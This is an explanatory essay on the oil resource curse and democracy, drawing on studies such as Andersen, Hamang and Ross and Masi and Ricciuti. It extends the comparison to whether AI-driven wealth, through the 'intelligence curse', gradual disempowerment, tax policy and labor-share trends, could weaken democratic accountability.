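Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil output per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. They measured democracy on a 100-point scale that combines fair elections, voting rights, and freedom of expression and association. Before the peak, these countries followed the average trend for the group. Fifteen years after it, they scored about 9 points higher than that trend would predict. The gain was about 13 points for countries that peaked after 1980 and about 20 for the six largest producers among them, though the last estimate has a wide margin of error because it covers so few countries.

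Comparing oil producers with one another partly addresses the concern that the Middle East is simply different. The order of events also fits the rentier effect. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak, while protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Repression did not increase. Some peaks coincided with upheavals such as a war or a coup, but the result held when Andersen and colleagues dropped all 13 countries where this might have mattered. However, compared with countries without oil, the producers that peaked after 1980 mostly only stopped falling further behind, and they remained much less democratic.

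In Ross's 2001 study, other minerals seemed to harm democracy as much as oil did. Ross (2013) narrowed this claim in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, naming only petroleum as a resource that makes authoritarian regimes more durable.

### Welfare without a vote in Oman

Oil-rich dictatorships differ in how well they provide for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea have both earned large oil rents per inhabitant without becoming democracies, but Oman built a broad system of schools and hospitals, while public services in Equatorial Guinea remained poor.

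*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2024) attributes such differences to the threats that rulers face. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers fought a left-wing rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar that aimed to overthrow the whole political order. Eibl and Hertog argue that such a threat gives an oil-rich elite a reason to win over the population with welfare. Equatorial Guinea's rulers have mostly faced the threat of coups, and a well-paid presidential guard can protect them from coups more cheaply than a health service could.

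In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, a threat of revolt leads to democracy when the elite cannot credibly promise to keep paying those who might revolt. Oman's rulers had oil income that did not depend on the rebels' work or taxes, and they invested it in services that would have been hard to withdraw. That may have made their promise easier to believe. Oil can let a government respond to popular pressure without giving up power, so good public services are poor evidence that people have a say in politics.

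### Countries that were democracies first

Norway was a long-established democracy when companies found oil in its waters in the late 1960s, and it remained one. Its fuel exports were 13 percent of GDP in 1995, according to Ross, slightly above his latest figure for Iran. But Norway was also already rich, with an economy that employed and taxed most of its people, so its case cannot show which of these advantages protected its democracy.

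Poorer democracies are more informative. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, studied what happened in 12 developing countries after the year when oil discoveries peaked, rather than after the first discovery. They compared each country with a weighted mix of countries without large oil discoveries, chosen to resemble it before that year. The table gives six of their results on the usual scale from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy).

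| Country | Peak of discoveries | Average score in the decade before | Score about 20 years later | Comparison's score at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1974 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Colombia | 1992 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| Mexico | 1977 | −6.0 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Brazil | 1975 | −8.5 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Cameroon | 1977 | −7.5 | −4.0 | 4.6 |
| Viet Nam | 1975 | −7.4 | −7.0 | 5.1 |

Masi and Ricciuti found no significant effect on democracy in India or Colombia, the only two countries that were highly democratic beforehand. Most of the others ended up less democratic than their comparison cases, although Brazil caught up after about ten years and the gaps in Mexico and Tunisia were mostly not significant. They suggest that as discoveries dwindle, rulers try to shut rivals out of what remains, and that democratic institutions stop them, but they did not test this.

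Two democracies are too few to support a general rule, and neither depended much on oil. Colombia's fuel exports were 3 percent of GDP in 1995, and India's share was too small to put it on Ross's list of the 25 most reliant countries. The comparisons can also mislead. Bulgaria, which became a democracy after Soviet power collapsed, makes up more than a third of the mix used for comparison with Viet Nam. Viet Nam's Communist Party kept control, but so did the one in neighboring Laos, which has almost no oil industry. Oil may therefore not explain the whole 12-point gap.

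Still, other research supports the general pattern. In a 2011 study that Masi and Ricciuti build on, Kevin Tsui found that larger oil discoveries slowed transitions to democracy in dictatorships but had no such effect in democracies. Oil seems to hinder the emergence of democracy more than its survival.

Venezuela is the main reason not to rely on this. It had been a democracy for four decades when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, and it exported more fuel relative to its economy than Norway did. By 2022, Andersen and colleagues counted it among the oil states that were much less democratic than similar countries without oil. Unlike Norway, Venezuela had gone through two decades of falling income before Chávez took office, and Przeworski and Limongi had found that democracies were most likely to fail when incomes were falling.

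## Would wealth produced by AI still support democracy?

Even the richest oil state needs people to teach, build, fight and staff its ministries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do most or all economically valuable human work, could produce wealth without them. The case that such wealth would no longer support democracy has five steps:

1. AI replaces most human labor.
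2. The income goes to the few people who own the AI and to the governments that tax them.
3. Rulers then gain little from educating citizens or listening to them.
4. Citizens can no longer put pressure on rulers by striking, withholding taxes or refusing to fight.
5. Democracy weakens, even though output rises.

All of this is consistent with Lipset's view that wealth helps democracy mainly through the schools, wages, middle class and independent organizations that usually come with it.

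### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this outcome the intelligence curse, after the resource curse. In their account, states and large companies care about ordinary people because they produce taxes and profits and can affect who holds power, by voting or by threatening revolt. Governments build schools, roads and reliable courts largely because a more productive population pays more tax. Companies pay high salaries because skilled workers can leave for a competitor. If AI does the same work more cheaply, this spending no longer pays off.

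Drago and Laine accept that people may still prefer humans in some jobs. Most parents would probably want a human teacher, for example. But a government has less reason to fund schools if the pupils will never earn a taxable wage, and parents without wages can't pay for teachers themselves.

They expect the curse to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, so oil states have a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI will keep improving. Oil producers tended to become more democratic after their output peaked, but AI may never peak.

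Drago and Laine also propose watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By their figures, oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. They expect taxes on AI companies to play a role similar to oil's, and think the curse is taking hold once a government's revenue looks more like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's than like the OECD average.

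Anyone can check this sign, but it measures a country's exposure to the curse rather than any harm. Norway would show it, yet is a healthy democracy. Drago and Laine name good institutions as one way to break the curse, though they doubt that many countries have them. Corporate tax revenue can also rise because companies are doing well and hiring. The sign would be stronger evidence if revenue from wage taxes were falling at the same time.

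### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without anyone intending it, and that even the owners of AI might lose control. People shape economies, states and cultures partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because all of these depend on human labor and thought. It is easy to overlook how much this dependence matters, since every society so far has had it.

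Competition then pushes companies to hand decisions to AI, because those that keep humans in charge lose business to those that use faster AI systems. Workers and employers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which speeds up the replacement. Companies can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, and more favorable laws bring more profits.

In the milder version of this future, people stay comfortable and the economy grows quickly, but they control a shrinking part of it. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. The milder version challenges the modernization hypothesis more, because rising incomes would no longer indicate that ordinary people's political position was secure. It is also hard to test, because people could be prosperous whether they were losing control or keeping it. Researchers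 would have to measure who makes decisions as well as how well people live.

### A shrinking middle class

In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson makes an argument closer to Lipset's. He distinguishes "networkers", who could work over the internet during the Covid-19 pandemic, from "caretakers", who had to be physically present. Motors replaced human muscle and electric communication made people who could process information more useful, so many more people became networkers in the twentieth century. Myerson suggests that this growth of a highly literate middle class may have helped democracy spread.

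AI could reverse the trend, because networkers take in text, data and images and produce more of them, and generative AI can learn to do this work. Myerson expects larger organizations with fewer people directing them, and more people in caretaking jobs. If employers pay a smaller premium for human intelligence, people also have less reason to invest in their own education, so he suggests taxing AI to subsidize education.

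This argument requires only that AI take over a large share of office work, which would take much less than AGI. Workers would still have some power, because nurses and electricians could strike. But the change could be dangerous well before the middle class became small. Lipset worried about rapid change, and the German case suggests that a middle class afraid of losing its position can turn against democracy.

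### Whether AI will replace most workers

Early forecasts were at least partly wrong about which workers AI would replace first. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021), the political scientist Carles Boix thought that AI would most probably replace unskilled and semi-skilled workers, while highly educated workers stayed in demand. He relied on a 2017 study that rated transport, production and office support jobs as the most at risk. Generative AI has since reached professional work too. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) suggests that AI may affect nonroutine jobs in particular, but finds that models differ widely on which jobs are vulnerable. Boix's main remedy, moving people into more skilled work, therefore looks less reliable than it did in 2021.

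So far, however, AI has mostly worked alongside people. *AI labor politics* reports that some firms had become more reluctant to fill entry-level jobs by 2025, but that there was no systematic evidence of widespread job loss. In November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that AI had displaced relatively few workers and had created new occupations, according to IANS's *US* (2026). He also saw signs that it was replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced ones.

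This is good evidence about the AI that companies were using when researchers collected the data, but much weaker evidence about AI that could do nearly every job, because a worker who makes AI more productive today may add nothing to a later system. Even with such AI, some customers might pay for human work. People who study the question also disagree about how likely the worst outcome is. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions under AGI as a tail risk, an unlikely but very harmful outcome, while Drago and Laine treat the intelligence curse as the default outcome.

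The political effect also depends on how far the labor share of national income (the part paid for work) falls. If that share is 60 percent and the government takes 30 percent of wages, taxes on work bring in 18 percent of national income. If the share falls to 10 percent, they bring in 3 percent at the same tax rate. The economy would have to grow sixfold for the government to collect the same amount from workers. Even then, if total revenue had kept pace with the economy, most of it would come from other sources.

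### Competition between AI companies

The owner of a good oil field can collect rent for decades, but AI companies have to keep investing to stay competitive. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* puts capital spending by the five largest cloud computing companies at roughly $380 billion in 2025 and estimates that it will reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. Money that a company must reinvest to stay in business is not rent, and a government that took most of it would soon have a weaker industry to tax.

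Competition could also spread the gains. Barr said AI might become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" that helps small businesses, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). If a few companies dominate the market instead, more of the gains will go to their owners. Barr noted that some researchers think AI has features that favor concentration, but he said competition had kept access fairly broad so far.

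This is a good reply to the claim that a few AI companies will collect most of the income, but price competition between those companies does little for workers. If AI can do someone's job, lower AI prices reduce the wage at which that person can compete. Customers and the owners of whatever is still scarce, such as land and energy, gain.

### Whether voters could share the wealth

Citizens who earn little could still vote to tax those who earn a lot. Boix gives two reasons to think that rich democracies would survive such a conflict. First, the rich should resist redistribution less as the economy grows. He cites research on all sovereign countries since 1900, which found that high development cancels out the harm that inequality does to democratic stability. Second, elections give politicians who fear losing office a reason to respond when voters suffer, whether with new programs for workers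 or with limits on the technology.

Boix says this depends on the shock not being too large or sudden, and on politicians answering to voters rather than donors. The richest 0.01 percent of American households gave 10 to 15 percent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, but 40 percent in 2012. He also thinks AI companies may oppose broad public spending if they need few workers. In the twentieth century, by contrast, businesses benefited from public health and education because they needed a capable workforce.

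Reuters reported that a voter backlash against the rapid AI buildout helped decide the US midterm elections of November 2026. But most of those voters still live in households that depend on wages or on pensions earned through work, so the election cannot show how much politicians would respond to people whose labor nobody needed.

Boix is less hopeful about poorer countries, which could lose their factories if robots make cheap labor unnecessary. He also thinks dictatorships are very unlikely to correct course in this way, especially if AI does not hurt their ruling classes. Like oil, AI may therefore do more to keep democracy from emerging than to end it where it exists.

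Governments would still have something to tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that revenue from taxes on labor approaches zero as a share of output when nearly all income goes to capital. Governments would then rely mainly on consumption taxes, which also reach people who live off their wealth. A constant 25 percent consumption tax has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent levy on existing wealth, because every dollar from either source buys a fifth less. The tax would therefore still raise revenue from existing wealth if wages disappeared.

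Consumption taxes stop working if AI companies reinvest almost everything and little of the income reaches people who spend it. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax AI capital directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since a larger harvest now leaves less to grow. Suppose AI capital, K, grows by a factor of G each year and the government takes a share τ. People consume τGK, and (1 − τ)GK is left for the following year. If people value next year's well-being at β times this year's, and their well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, the part of their total well-being that depends on the tax is:

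ln τ / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)²

This is highest when τ = 1 − β. With a typical β of 0.96, the best tax is 4 percent a year, however fast the capital grows. Under another standard assumption about how people weigh the present against the future, the best tax is about 11 percent a year if capital grows by 20 percent a year before tax.

A modest tax could therefore support people well if the stock of AI capital were large enough. But the calculation assumes a government that wants to maximize ordinary people's well-being, and Drago and Laine doubt that governments would still have a reason to do so. It also leaves out the possibility that the capital could move to other countries.

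The taxes economists like best may also be the most dangerous for democracy. Taxes on rent do not discourage investment, and Korinek and Lockwood also see advantages in public ownership of shares in AI companies. But either could let a government fund itself with income that does not depend on its people's work, as a rentier state does. Giving the shares to individuals would reduce this problem. Boix discusses one version, universal basic capital, in which each person receives capital at birth and can spend only the returns. This would spread property widely, which Vanhanen saw as one of the real foundations of democracy. People would still need a government that respected their ownership.

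### Whether AI capital can move

Boix had another reason for optimism, based on his theory of asset mobility. He thought digital know-how could be used almost anywhere, so governments would find it hard to control and its owners would have less to fear from voters.

Von Knebel (2026) takes the opposite view in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of explanations for the rise of democracy. He acknowledges a dispute over whether data and computing power resemble oil, but still lists a lack of mobile capital among his reasons for pessimism. He gives little evidence for taking that side of the dispute.

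Recent investment gives him some support. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* finds that AI's computing needs have increased both the concentration of capital and investment in fixed assets, which gives technology companies more reason to seek influence over their regulators. FCLTGlobal's *With SpaceX, Anthropic, and OpenAI preparing to IPO* likewise reports that leading companies spent two decades moving away from physical assets, but that AI has led the largest technology firms to put unprecedented sums into data centers and chips.

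However, AI capital seems to become more mobile over time, unlike an oil field. The owner of a data center cannot easily move the building or its power supply, but can copy the AI model to another country and build the next data center there. Chips also go out of date, unlike oil in the ground. A government could probably tax existing data centers heavily for a while, but would risk losing future ones.

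Mobile and fixed AI capital each help democracy in one way and hurt it in another. If AI capital is mobile, its owners have less reason to oppose elections, but countries will compete to attract it with low taxes. Drago and Laine expect this competition to limit transfers, because a country that taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind its rivals. If AI capital is fixed, voters can tax it more heavily, but its owners have more to lose from democracy.

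### Strikes, soldiers and votes

AI could also make repression cheaper. In the earlier example, an elite that could move its capital abroad for 20 a year had no reason to spend 40 on repression. If automated surveillance and policing cut that cost to 10, the elite would choose repression even though its capital was mobile.

Drago and Laine argue that AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolt hopeless. They accept that the threat of revolt led rulers in countries such as Oman to provide welfare, but think that rulers could withdraw that welfare once the threat was gone. In Acemoglu and Robinson's bargaining theory, an elite that never faces a credible threat has no reason to share power.

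Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws were passed around the time of major wars, and von Knebel argues that leaders extended the vote partly because they needed willing soldiers. Automated weapons would reduce that need. But they might also spread to groups outside the government, in which case rulers would still have to keep the public content to avoid a revolt. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, and notes that countries with heavily armed citizens are not generally more democratic. If he is right, people would lose more political power by becoming unnecessary as workers and soldiers than by losing the ability to revolt.

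In an existing democracy, people don't need a job to vote. Pensioners have political influence in many countries even though most of them no longer work. But their societies still depend on workers, and human soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders. A government that lost an election might find it easier to stay in power if machines did most of the work, including that of soldiers and officials, and obeyed whoever controlled them.

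### What the labor share shows so far

In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income, the total income earned from production in the country. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share is below half. The share has fallen because profits have grown faster than pay, so workers are not necessarily earning less.

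The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* uses a different measure, which covers businesses outside farming, so the two figures don't show a fall of three points in one quarter. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the bureau's measure stood at 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. On this measure, the US labor share has fallen considerably, although Kulveit and colleagues described it as remarkably stable at around 60 percent for over a century.

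Most of that fall came before generative AI, so something else must have caused it. AI may have contributed to the latest decline, but the timing alone cannot establish this. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, says that the recent productivity gains also predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). The figures also do not measure any political effect. Income has shifted toward capital, but workers still receive about half of the total, and the intelligence curse depends on a much larger fall in their share.
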